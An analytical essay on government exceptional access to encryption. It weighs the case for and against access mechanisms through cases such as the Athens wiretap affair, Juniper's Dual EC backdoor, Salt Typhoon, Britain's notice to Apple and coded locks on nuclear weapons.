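A company that cannot decrypt its customers' messages can tell every government so, but once it can decrypt them for the FBI, it needs another reason to refuse the Chinese government. Neumann and colleagues ask what a British developer should do if Chinese citizens use its app, and who would decide which countries respect the law enough to take part. Landau similarly warns that if the device at Apple were in the United States, China might insist on having its own for phones sold in China.

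Several democracies have since sought such powers. Britain has used a 2016 law against Apple. In September 2026 Canada's Senate was considering a Lawful Access Act. Kolaja and Maheshwari's *Open letter from European civil society organisations on encryption and privacy threats* calls for European pressure on Canada to remove the bill's "surveillance capability mandates".

The risk that an access key will be lost rises with the number of governments that hold one. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 1% chance of losing control of its key in any given year, independently of the others. If p is the annual chance for one holder, the chance of at least one loss among n holders over t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(nt). With one holder, that is about 10% over a decade. With fifty, it is about 40% in the first year and more than 99% over the decade. A loss in one country would not necessarily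 expose users everywhere, but a system with fifty careful holders can still be much less safe than a system with one.

### Impossible, or not yet done?

People who oppose exceptional access often make the strong claim that nobody can ever confine an access mechanism to its rightful users. In 2025 the European Commission promised a "technology roadmap" towards lawful access that would also safeguard cybersecurity. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, reports that someone in the security community drew much applause by translating this as a roadmap for "a square that is also round".

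The serious argument behind the joke is that software can check the key but not the person using it, as with the court's key to the patrol machines. But this applies to every key. Apple holds keys that authorise software for iPhones, and a thief who stole them might be able to put spying software on a great many phones. The company has used such keys since the iPhone's early years without any publicly known theft. Access keys would be harder to protect, because far more people would have a reason to use them and because reading a copied message leaves no trace on the victim's phone. But this is a difference of degree. It is easy to encrypt a message so that two keys can open it, and there is no theorem that the holder of the second key must eventually lose it.

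The cryptographers' papers mostly support the weaker claim that none of the mechanisms proposed so far can be trusted at the scale governments want. The 1997 finding concerned the state of the art at the time. In 2015 Neumann and colleagues called the proposals "unworkable in practice", asked governments to publish concrete technical requirements for others to examine, and told legislators to reject any proposal that lacked them. A year later Landau encouraged a more detailed specification of the proposal about Apple so that it could be rigorously evaluated. These requests for detail suggest that the cryptographers did not think the task logically impossible.

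The weaker claim is still hard to rebut, because more than thirty years after Clipper, nobody has produced an exceptional-access design for mass-market messaging that security researchers broadly accept. But the claim is about mechanisms that would cover a large part of the internet, work quickly, operate in secret and serve many governments. Anyone who applies it to a different kind of mechanism has to check which of those conditions still hold.

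### The case for access

James Comey, then director of the FBI, set out the police's position in a speech in October 2014. He said investigators often had a court's permission to read a suspect's messages but no technical means of doing so. He wanted a "front door" that the law would create openly, not a secret backdoor. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin (2026) quotes the British government's version of the argument, which is that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and the online world is no different. A society that accepts search warrants has already decided that privacy is not absolute, and it may reasonably object when a phone company's engineers decide otherwise.

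Police numbers have been a poor guide to the size of the problem. In 1992 an FBI unit predicted that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and that in the worst case all of them might be useless. Neumann and colleagues point out that this never happened and that police surveillance became much more effective. In early 2018 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said agents had been unable to open 7,775 devices in a year. The bureau later admitted it had counted many of them more than once, and the Washington Post reported the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

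The 1992 forecast was wrong, but the police may still have grounds for complaint now. In 2016, after the cryptographers had written their column, WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. The European Commission cites studies that found about 70% of popular chat platforms offer it. A group of experts advising the EU called end-to-end encryption "the biggest technical challenge" for investigators, according to TechRadar's *The EU wants to decrypt your private data by 2030*.

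Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two technical directors at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made a more careful case in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018). They accepted that governments should not have unlimited access to people's data, that investigators cannot expect to gain access every time, and that a mechanism should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users. They also wanted the details debated in public. If the police can accept some failures, a scheme can handle keys more slowly and carefully, which somewhat weakens the premise about speed.

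Their best-known suggestion was that a company could add the police to an encrypted chat as an extra participant. The encryption would still work, but the app would have to hide the police from the other participants. Forty-seven organisations, companies and experts, including Apple and WhatsApp, objected in a 2019 open letter that users could then no longer rely on an app to show them whom they were talking to.

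The two sides also disagree about whether access would catch the right people. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar counted 865 encryption products in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), 546 of them from outside the United States, so a cautious criminal has many alternatives. As Martin recalls, the GCHQ officials answered that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew an access scheme existed. Both points can be right, because many offenders use whatever app their friends use, while organised gangs have paid for special encrypted phones.

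A committee of the US National Academies tried to give legislators a way through the quarrel in *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018). Its members included Landau as well as people who had worked in law enforcement. They took no position on whether governments should require access. Instead they listed eight questions to ask about any proposal:

- Would it give investigators access at the scale, speed and reliability they want?
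- What would it do to the security of the data or devices, and to cybersecurity generally?
- How would it affect privacy, civil liberties and human rights?
- How would it affect commerce and innovation?
- What would it cost, and who would pay?
- Does it fit existing law and the government's other priorities?
- How would other countries react, and how would it affect them?
- Could anyone evaluate and oversee it effectively once it was running?

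Nobody can answer these questions until a government describes a real scheme, and an opponent has to do more than show that the scheme carries some risk.

### Lawful hacking

In *Lawful Hacking* (2014), Bellovin, Blaze, Clark and Landau proposed that police use the unintended flaws already in phones and computers instead of making companies add new ones. Investigators would first identify a suspect's device and software. They would then get a warrant, find or buy a way to exploit a flaw in that software, and install a program that records the suspect's communications before the device encrypts them or after it decrypts them.

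The method is slow and expensive, and it sometimes fails. The four authors see some benefit in this, because police who have to work for each target are less likely to spy on everybody. The method also leaves no master key for a thief to take. The idea had an early test in 2016, when Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had obtained a court order against Apple, but dropped the case after paying an outside party to open the phone. A senator later put the price at $900,000.

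The danger is that the police come to depend on flaws that they should be helping to fix. A flaw in a suspect's phone is also in the phones of judges, nurses and police officers. Bellovin and colleagues therefore want investigators to report each flaw to the manufacturer as soon as they find or buy it. Investigators can keep using the flaw for a while, since manufacturers need time to write a repair and many users are slow to install one. Agencies have not always reported flaws so promptly. The National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before hackers published its tool in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a repair the month before, but many computers still lacked it in May, when criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

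Hacking can also affect many people besides a single suspect. In 2020 French and Dutch police revealed that they had been reading messages on EncroChat, an encrypted phone service with around 60,000 users, after French investigators put software on the handsets. The operation led to thousands of arrests, but it also covered users against whom the police had no individual evidence beforehand.

### Britain's order to Apple

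Britain's dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts a user's online backups with keys stored only on the user's devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys to much of this data and can hand the contents to the police. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary serve a "technical capability notice", an order requiring a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The press reported such a notice to Apple in February 2025, and Apple withdrew the feature from British users the same month.

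Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears cases about surveillance and national security. The home secretary wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), recount what followed. In April 2025 the tribunal disclosed the parties' names and the subject of the case. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into American citizens' data. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

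On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Ministers had insisted that confirming it would harm national security, but the judges found that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, Stanciuc reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026). The government replied that the notice only required Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. The notice's contents remained unpublished, and the tribunal had not yet considered whether it was lawful. The parties hoped for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. In late November, people outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a digest from the anoni.net community.

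The case supports two of the cryptographers' premises. First, Apple removed a protection from British users, although it is not publicly known to have built a new access mechanism. Second, secrecy kept people from examining the demand. Apple needed British permission to brief American officials, and two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that the company could brief the vice-president and the attorney general but could not discuss the details with Congress. The case provides no evidence about whether thieves would exploit an access mechanism, because nobody has shown that Apple built one.

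### The European Union's plans

The EU is pursuing access in two ways. One is a regulation against child sexual abuse, which opponents call Chat Control. The Commission's proposal of May 2022 covered end-to-end encrypted messages. Companies would have had to scan these on the user's device, a method that Abelson and colleagues had criticised the year before. The European Parliament rejected this, and the member states eventually did too (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

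By the end of November 2026, negotiators had provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of the regulation, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Temporary rules let companies keep scanning unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028, but negotiators still disagreed about permanent rules. Parliament's team wanted searches only for known material, aimed at particular users and approved by a judge. The next round of talks was due on 8 December. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed a letter opposing it.

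The other path is the technology roadmap. In June 2025 the European Commission's *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption* gave a group of up to 15 experts the task of identifying technical options that give police lawful access "without undermining cybersecurity", judging how well each would work, and recommending how to develop the suitable ones. A month earlier, 39 organisations and 43 experts had asked to take part, according to EDRi's *Technical experts call on Commissioner Virkkunen for a seat on the table* (2025). Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* reported that the Commission had given no sign that it would propose a law requiring companies to break encryption.

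The roadmap was due in the second quarter of 2026, but the Commission was still preparing it on 12 June, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Encryption and concerns about access to private online communication* (2026). In the agency's survey of 26,453 people, 77% called encryption important for their private messages, 62% worried about criminals reading those messages, and 37% worried about the police doing so.

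If the strong claim is right, the experts will find no built-in access mechanism that meets the Commission's terms. They could still recommend other methods, because the terms also cover digital forensics, decryption tools and "remote data collection", which could include lawful hacking. Police can use all of these without requiring a company to build a new way in.

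## What happened when access mechanisms were built into networks

Phone companies have built wiretapping into their networks for decades. In the United States the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires it, and many other countries have similar laws. This record offers a test of the claim that nobody can confine such access to its rightful users. Critics point most often to an illegal phone-tapping operation in Athens, to altered code in firewalls from the American company Juniper Networks, and to break-ins at phone companies by a Chinese hacking group called Salt Typhoon.

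### The Athens affair

Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair* (2007), reconstructed this case from testimony to the Greek parliament, technical documents and interviews. In early 2003 Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile phone company, upgraded the software on its switches, the large computers that connect calls. The switches came from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, and the new software included a wiretapping program that could copy a call passing through a switch and send the copy to another line, normally one belonging to the police.

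Ericsson sold the controls for this program separately. Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that phone companies had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords that activated the feature. A phone company's staff would start each tap by entering its warrant in Ericsson's management software. An auditor could then find any tap without a warrant by comparing the warrants with the taps running on the switch. Vodafone had not bought the management software, so its switches contained the code for tapping calls but had no means of auditing the taps.

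Between 4 and 10 August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software on three of the switches. This software sent commands directly to Ericsson's wiretapping program, so the intruders did not need the management software or its passwords. The intruders' software sent copies of calls to 14 mobile phones they had registered, and it hid the taps from Vodafone's technicians. The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy.

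The intruders accidentally exposed themselves on 24 January 2005, when an update to their software stopped some text messages from getting through. The switch automatically reported the failures, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers searched stored copies of the switch's memory and found the tapped numbers, along with the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of unauthorised code. They alerted Vodafone on 4 March, seven months after the intruders had first installed the code.

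Vodafone's chief executive had the software removed within days, which probably warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. The company also lost much of the evidence. Its switches kept some logs for only five days, and an upgrade wiped others. According to a state report, the last person to access the switch before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge, but Vodafone later destroyed the visitors' books on its normal schedule. Greece's communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million. In 2015 a Greek judge issued an arrest warrant for a former official at the American embassy, but no court is publicly known to have convicted anyone of the tapping.

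The intruders bypassed the software that would have required a key, so they did not need to steal one. Vodafone itself had never used the wiretapping program, which shows that an access mechanism can be dangerous even when its owner leaves it switched off.

### Juniper's random numbers

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls encrypted traffic between the offices of companies and government agencies. Encryption software makes secret keys from random numbers that an eavesdropper must not be able to predict. From 2008 Juniper's software used a random-number generator called Dual EC, which the National Security Agency had designed. Two cryptographers at Microsoft had shown in 2007 that whoever chose the generator's constants could have given themselves a backdoor.

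The constants are two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where it is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work backwards and find the number. The generator holds a secret number s. It computes sQ and releases most of the result as its random output, then computes sP to get its next secret number. An outsider who sees sQ cannot work out s. But anyone who chose the points so that P = dQ, and kept d, can multiply the output by d. Since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, the result gives them the next secret number and therefore all later output. The generator leaves 16 binary digits out of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

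In theory, only someone who knows d can use this access mechanism, and everyone else sees numbers that look random. Intelligence officials call such a weakness "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us".

Juniper used its own Q instead of the one in the American government's standard, and it is not publicly known whether anyone held the matching d. In 2012 an intruder with access to Juniper's code replaced that Q with another. Juniper announced in December 2015 that an internal review had found unauthorised code. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) then took the software apart and found, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, that the new Q let someone decrypt recorded traffic without touching the firewall. If anyone had been able to use the old Q this way, they lost that ability when the intruder replaced it. Customers saw no difference, because the firewalls went on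 encrypting their traffic.

It is still unclear whether the original weakness was a deliberate backdoor. Juniper's software was supposed to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have made the weakness useless, but a programming error caused the software to skip that step. The company told members of Congress in 2020 that it had added Dual EC at a customer's request. Press reports the next year identified the customer as the Pentagon and blamed the 2012 change on Chinese hackers. No government has admitted to holding a key, so the case is weaker evidence about lawful access than the Athens affair.

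It does show how an intruder can defeat a mechanism without learning its secret. The same could happen to the patrol machines if someone at the manufacturer swapped the supreme court's public key for their own, and the judges might not find out until they tried to stop the minister.

### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese hacking group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into American internet and phone companies. Some of the world's largest telecom companies first heard of the group from that report, according to the news site CyberScoop. The hackers had reached the systems phone companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI is probing ‘suspicious’ breach into bureau networks* (2026). In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, said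 the hackers had copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests.

The known extent of the campaign has grown. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, counts at least nine major American providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. In 2025, CyberScoop put the number of firms at about 80. That August, the FBI said the hackers had struck at least 200 American organisations and had victims in 80 countries. These larger counts include organisations other than phone companies, and they don't show how many wiretap systems the hackers entered.

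The hackers mostly took call records, which list who contacted whom and when. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) describes a briefing in which a senior FBI official said that most of the people affected were probably in the Washington area. In a limited number of cases, the hackers also sought particular people's calls and text messages. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that they targeted officials from both presidential campaigns, including Donald Trump. Public accounts do not establish whether they listened to these calls through the wiretap systems or some other way.

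A spy who breaks into a wiretap system can learn a great deal without hearing a call, because the system contains the numbers the police are watching. A Chinese intelligence officer who found an agent's number there could warn the agent, or leave the tap in place and use it to feed the FBI false information. A wiretap system can therefore harm investigators as well as the people whose calls it exposes. Officials have not said publicly whether any Chinese agent escaped this way.

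The campaign had gone on for up to two years before officials described it publicly, according to the trade site Cybersecurity Dive. CISA first noticed the group on federal networks, before it knew that the group was also inside phone companies. In December 2024, months into the investigation, officials thought the hackers probably still had access.

The FBI later had a breach of its own. On 17 February 2026 it noticed unusual activity on its Digital Collection System Network. Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026) reported that the network held the results of legal requests, including those from pen registers, which record the numbers a phone calls but not the conversation. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reported that the bureau uses the affected networks to manage wiretaps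 and other surveillance. Investigators suspected Chinese hackers, and Malwarebytes' *Hackers may have breached FBI wiretap network via supply chain* (2026) reported that the hackers might have entered through a supplier.

Better security at the phone companies would not have prevented this breach, because the data had already reached the police. The public record does not show whether the intruders could start or change wiretaps, or only read what was on the network.

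Other break-ins at the FBI in 2026 are less relevant. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) describes one that hit the bureau's job site in September and another that reportedly hit a national crime database in November. On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers with ties to China had probably used an AI tool called Artex against sensitive CIA and FBI networks. The Jerusalem Post's account, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, mentions no wiretap system.

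### Was the access mechanism to blame?

Salt Typhoon often entered networks through ordinary weaknesses. In several cases the hackers used known flaws in old network equipment, including a Cisco flaw from 2018, or passwords stolen elsewhere, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*. They then moved on to other systems, some of which supported wiretaps. In a November 2025 letter, US senators Wyden and Warner complained that some providers had reused passwords across their equipment and let their most powerful administrators log in without a second check, such as a code from a phone.

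The government had some warning. A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 described "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, but the agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Wyden argues that Congress could have set security standards in time if CISA had published the report. Two former officials gave Gallagher accounts that make this less certain. One of the weaknesses in the report was SS7, an old system that phone networks use to exchange instructions. Both officials said the hackers had not used SS7 to get in, and one said the hackers had used it only for some early reconnaissance.

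T-Mobile had to support wiretaps under the same law as AT&T and Verizon, but it largely avoided a widespread breach. Its security staff had spent months looking for suspicious activity and caught the hackers early. In 2024 its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Good defenders can therefore greatly reduce the harm, even in a network with a built-in wiretap mechanism.

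Imagining the same intruders in a network without the access mechanism helps show how much of the blame it deserves. In Athens, people skilled enough to alter 29 parts of a switch's software might have written their own wiretapping program. But they would have needed more code, with more chances for a mistake like the one that eventually exposed them. At Juniper, the intruder could have planted a different weakness, and did add a second one that let anyone who knew a particular password log in as an administrator. But changing a constant was much harder to spot than adding a new decryption feature would have been. The Salt Typhoon hackers could have stolen call records from a company with no wiretap system, since phone companies keep these for billing, but they would have had more trouble finding out whom the police were watching.

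The cryptographers object that an access mechanism gives an intruder more to steal or control, and that governments entrust it to companies whose security varies widely. This objection holds even if the mechanism did not let the intruders in. In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis describes how two of the cryptographers reacted to the Athens affair. Matt Blaze saw it as evidence that wiretapping interfaces invite abuse. Steven Bellovin agreed but also stressed logging and procedure, which Spinellis and Prevelakis had found severely lacking at Vodafone. The two explanations are compatible, because Vodafone's poor records made it easier to misuse Ericsson's program without leaving a trail.

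Blaming a breach on poor security is a weak defence of an access mandate that covers hundreds of companies, because some of them will always be careless. It is a better defence of a mechanism run by one well-funded institution, although the FBI's breach shows that such an institution can fail too.

After Salt Typhoon, the FBI and CISA advised Americans to send messages only through encrypted apps, although law enforcement agencies had complained for years that encryption hampered them (Washington Examiner, *China's 'Salt Typhoon' telecom hack has sent shockwaves*, 2025). A hacker inside a phone company can read ordinary text messages but not the contents of end-to-end encrypted ones. This is a point in favour of systems without built-in access. But CALEA is not the only reason phone calls and text messages lack end-to-end encryption. Phone networks worked without it long before CALEA passed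 in 1994, and the law does not forbid customers to use it.

### Three failures out of how many?

These cases are famous because something went wrong. Journalists seldom write about a wiretap system that has worked for twenty years without a known intrusion, so these cases are poor evidence of how often such systems fail.

American judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps that ended in 2025, down from 4,148 in 2015, according to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. About 1,400 of the 1,735 went into operation, for an average of 47 days each, or roughly 180 reported taps on a typical day. The wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of the year. Investigators encountered encryption in 525 of the wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of these, so built-in access at the phone company was often not enough.

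The true number of lawful intercepts is higher than the U.S. Courts count, which leaves out wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and most uses of pen registers. The courts had received no matching report from prosecutors for 329 of the wiretaps that judges reported in 2025. An article on the legal site JD Supra quotes a 2021 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, which found that every county prosecutor might understand the reporting form differently.

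The risk of an intrusion depends mainly on how many systems have the mechanism, how long they have it and how well their owners protect them. It has little to do with the number of warrants. The intruders in Athens tapped about 100 phones, even though Vodafone had made no lawful use of Ericsson's program. Dividing the handful of known scandals by the thousands of lawful wiretaps each year therefore doesn't show how rare misuse is. It also compares different things, because a scandal is an intrusion into a whole system, through which intruders may tap many phones, whereas each lawful wiretap is a single use.

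A better measure would be the number of intrusions per network per year. Suppose that 500 networks had each had a wiretap mechanism for 20 years, and that intruders had misused the mechanism in ten of them. Each network would average one misuse every 1,000 years, but a country with 500 such networks would still expect one every two years. Nobody has published the figures needed to do this calculation for real networks.

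The number of intrusions is also uncertain because some never become public. The Athens operation ran for seven months, the altered constant stayed in Juniper's software for about three years, and Salt Typhoon was inside phone companies for up to two years. Vodafone might have taken much longer to discover the taps if the intruders had tested their update more carefully. If only one misuse in ten became public, three known cases would imply about thirty in total. The true fraction could be much higher or lower, and a capable spy agency has a strong incentive to keep it low.

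Tests of equipment avoid part of this problem, because testers don't select only switches that somebody has already broken into. The technical report that accompanied Neumann and colleagues' 2015 column includes such evidence from Richard George, a former technical director at the National Security Agency. The agency tested switches with CALEA wiretapping features before the Defense Department used them, and it found security problems in every one. This suggests that the weaknesses were common. But the tests don't show how often intruders exploited them, and switches without wiretapping features might have failed some of the same tests.

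The record therefore shows that nobody can guarantee an access mechanism will stay under the control of its rightful users. It doesn't show that every mechanism will eventually be compromised, because nobody knows how many have stayed secure. A more practical problem for a government considering a new mechanism is that it may not learn of a failure for months or years. An intruder in a wiretap system can spend that time listening, while an intruder in a system for taking control of police machines could spend it preparing to use them. The government might not notice until the machines began obeying someone else.

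## Remote locks and switches on weapons and robots

Some weapons have a mechanism that lets one party control whether another can use them. The best documented is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, joined members of a congressional committee on a tour of the sites in Europe where the United States kept nuclear weapons for its NATO allies. At one airbase he saw West German fighter-bombers loaded with American nuclear bombs. He asked the young American soldier guarding them what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to shoot the bombs, according to Burr (2014) in *Newly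 Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*.

President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to European allies until there was a plan to lock them, according to the National Security Archive. On 6 June 1962 he ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

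- stop a single psychotic individual
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle
- make the weapons useless to anyone who seized them

Wiesner thought existing precautions dealt at least partly with the lone individual. The last aim could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

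To a West German commander, the lock was a full override, because a foreign president could keep the bombs from working. It also made the Pentagon more willing to put weapons in dangerous places. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, explains that the army wanted nuclear weapons close to the East German border, where invading troops might capture them or a desperate junior officer might fire one.

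Early locks took codes of only three or four digits. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a thief who tried one every five seconds could try them all in about 14 hours. Later locks therefore disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, and only the factory can repair it. If such a lock takes a 12-digit code and allows ten tries, a thief who guesses at random has one chance in 100 billion. Some locks also let two people each hold half of the code, so that neither can arm the weapon alone.

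Wiesner pointed out that officials could keep the code at any level of command. They could even give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would make it as ready to fire as before. The hardware ensures only that someone must enter the code, and officials set a separate rule for who knows it.

### Always and never

Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, described the main difficulty to the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, but must never go off by accident or without authorization. Precautions that serve one aim tend to harm the other.

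A rule that two officers must act together shows the trade-off. Suppose each officer has a 1% chance of being dead or out of reach when a genuine order arrives, and a one in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without an order. With one officer in charge, 1% of genuine orders fail. With two, about 2% fail, but the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to one in a million, provided that neither officer can influence or force the other. Most civilians would probably accept that trade-off, but a general who expects a surprise attack might not.

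People who find a lock too restrictive may also look for a way around it. Feaver calls this the "paradox of control". Tighter restrictions from senior leaders give subordinates more reason to create workarounds, which the leaders may never hear about.

### Eight zeros

The most famous such workaround involved Minuteman, a nuclear missile kept in underground silos in the United States. Officials were slow to decide whether it needed a lock, and in August 1963 they were still waiting for a feasibility report, according to a summary of the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Robert McNamara, who was then defense secretary, later said he had personally made sure the missiles got locks.

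Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told McNamara that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had installed the locks but set them all to 00000000 (Blair 2004, *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*). The launch checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled any digit other than zero. According to Blair, the generals feared a delay in wartime more than a launch without orders. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

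The Air Force denied the story, telling Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014). Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual gave 00000000 as the normal setting of the switches, and the launch checklist had no step for entering another code. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 describes how the command removed the enabling code from the launch centres and fitted new panels, which worked only with a code sent as part of the launch order. The command wanted to let one of the two officers sleep on duty and needed something to replace the check that the second officer provided; it had not suddenly become more worried about rogue officers.

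These documents support Blair on the main point, that until 1977 a crew had everything it needed to launch. The Air Force's denial could still be literally true if the switches were only resting at zero, and equipment in the launch centre supplied the real code. But a code stored in the same room would not have restrained the crew either.

Bellovin adds that the Minuteman locks were not strictly permissive action links, because they controlled the missile's launch system and not the warhead. He also argues that the links were meant to guard only against allies and against enemies who might capture a weapon, never against American launch officers. That seems too strong, since Wiesner's list included unauthorised use by American forces. But his argument helps explain why Strategic Air Command, whose missiles stood on American soil, saw little need for a lock.

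### Submarines that need no code

Britain decided not to fit locks to its nuclear weapons. The government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, recommended them in 1966, but the Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy orders. The Royal Air Force did not fit them either. Jones reports in *British nukes were protected by bike locks* that until 1998 an RAF crew could arm a bomb by turning a key like a bicycle lock's. When the BBC broadcast these findings in 2007, the Ministry of Defence defended its safeguards (Space Daily, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007).

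Britain now keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and doesn't lock them with codes sent from outside, because a surprise attack on London might kill everyone who could send one. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to every submarine commander, to be opened only after such an attack, saying whether to retaliate. If the missiles were locked, the commander could not carry out an order to retaliate. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was once responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* that each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch. The commander must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter, but no machine enforces them from outside. Britain has given priority to ensuring that the missiles can always be launched when ordered, and relies on its crews to ensure that they are never launched otherwise.

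### Whom the locks restrain

A permissive action link stops a general from using a nuclear weapon without the president, but it does not restrain the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) explains that an American president needs nobody's consent to order a launch, and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead them to consult and seek changes to the order than to refuse it.

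So these locks protect the ruler's control over subordinates. They would make an automated police force more obedient to the interior minister by stopping anyone else from using the machines. In the nuclear system, the only check on the president is still the people between the order and the missile. Feaver observes that engineers could have removed those people decades ago, but that every generation of leaders has thought doing so would be extremely foolish.

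The same hardware could restrain a president if someone else held part of the code. For example, Congress could require its leaders to enter their part of the code before the United States used nuclear weapons first. Members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict first use. Even people who want more consultation accept that there would be no time for it during a nuclear attack, when by some estimates the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The system would therefore need an exception for attacks, and a president could bypass the lock by falsely claiming that one was under way.

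As far as anyone outside government knows, nobody has ever detonated a nuclear weapon without authority. This is some evidence that a state can keep a coded lock under control for decades. But presidents wanted these locks to work. A ruler would often want a lock held by a court to fail, and the nuclear record doesn't show whether a lock would hold up in that case.

### Kill switches for exported arms

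In June 2014 the militant group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with American tanks, helicopters and anti-aircraft guns that the Iraqi army had left behind. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, responded in Scientific American with *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. He asked why an army could not remotely disable a stolen tank, as owners could already do with a stolen iPhone.

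Zittrain preferred a system of renewal, in which a tank would stop working after a set date unless it received a signed code from a satellite. The codes would arrive routinely unless someone reported the tank stolen. He considered giving the switch to the army that bought the weapons or to an outsider, either the country that sold them or the United Nations Security Council. If the seller held the switch, Zittrain wrote, arms would become a service instead of a product, and many customers would go elsewhere.

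He later regretted the name, saying in *Should weapons have a kill switch?* (Johnson and Alluri, 2015) that he meant a "not kill switch", which buyers would know about and accept. He also said in Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* that a hacker who attacked an expiry system could at most keep a weapon running past its date. This overlooks jamming, which can disable a weapon by blocking its renewals. With monthly renewals, an enemy would have to block the satellite signal for weeks. A longer interval gives more protection against jamming but lets a thief use the tank for longer.

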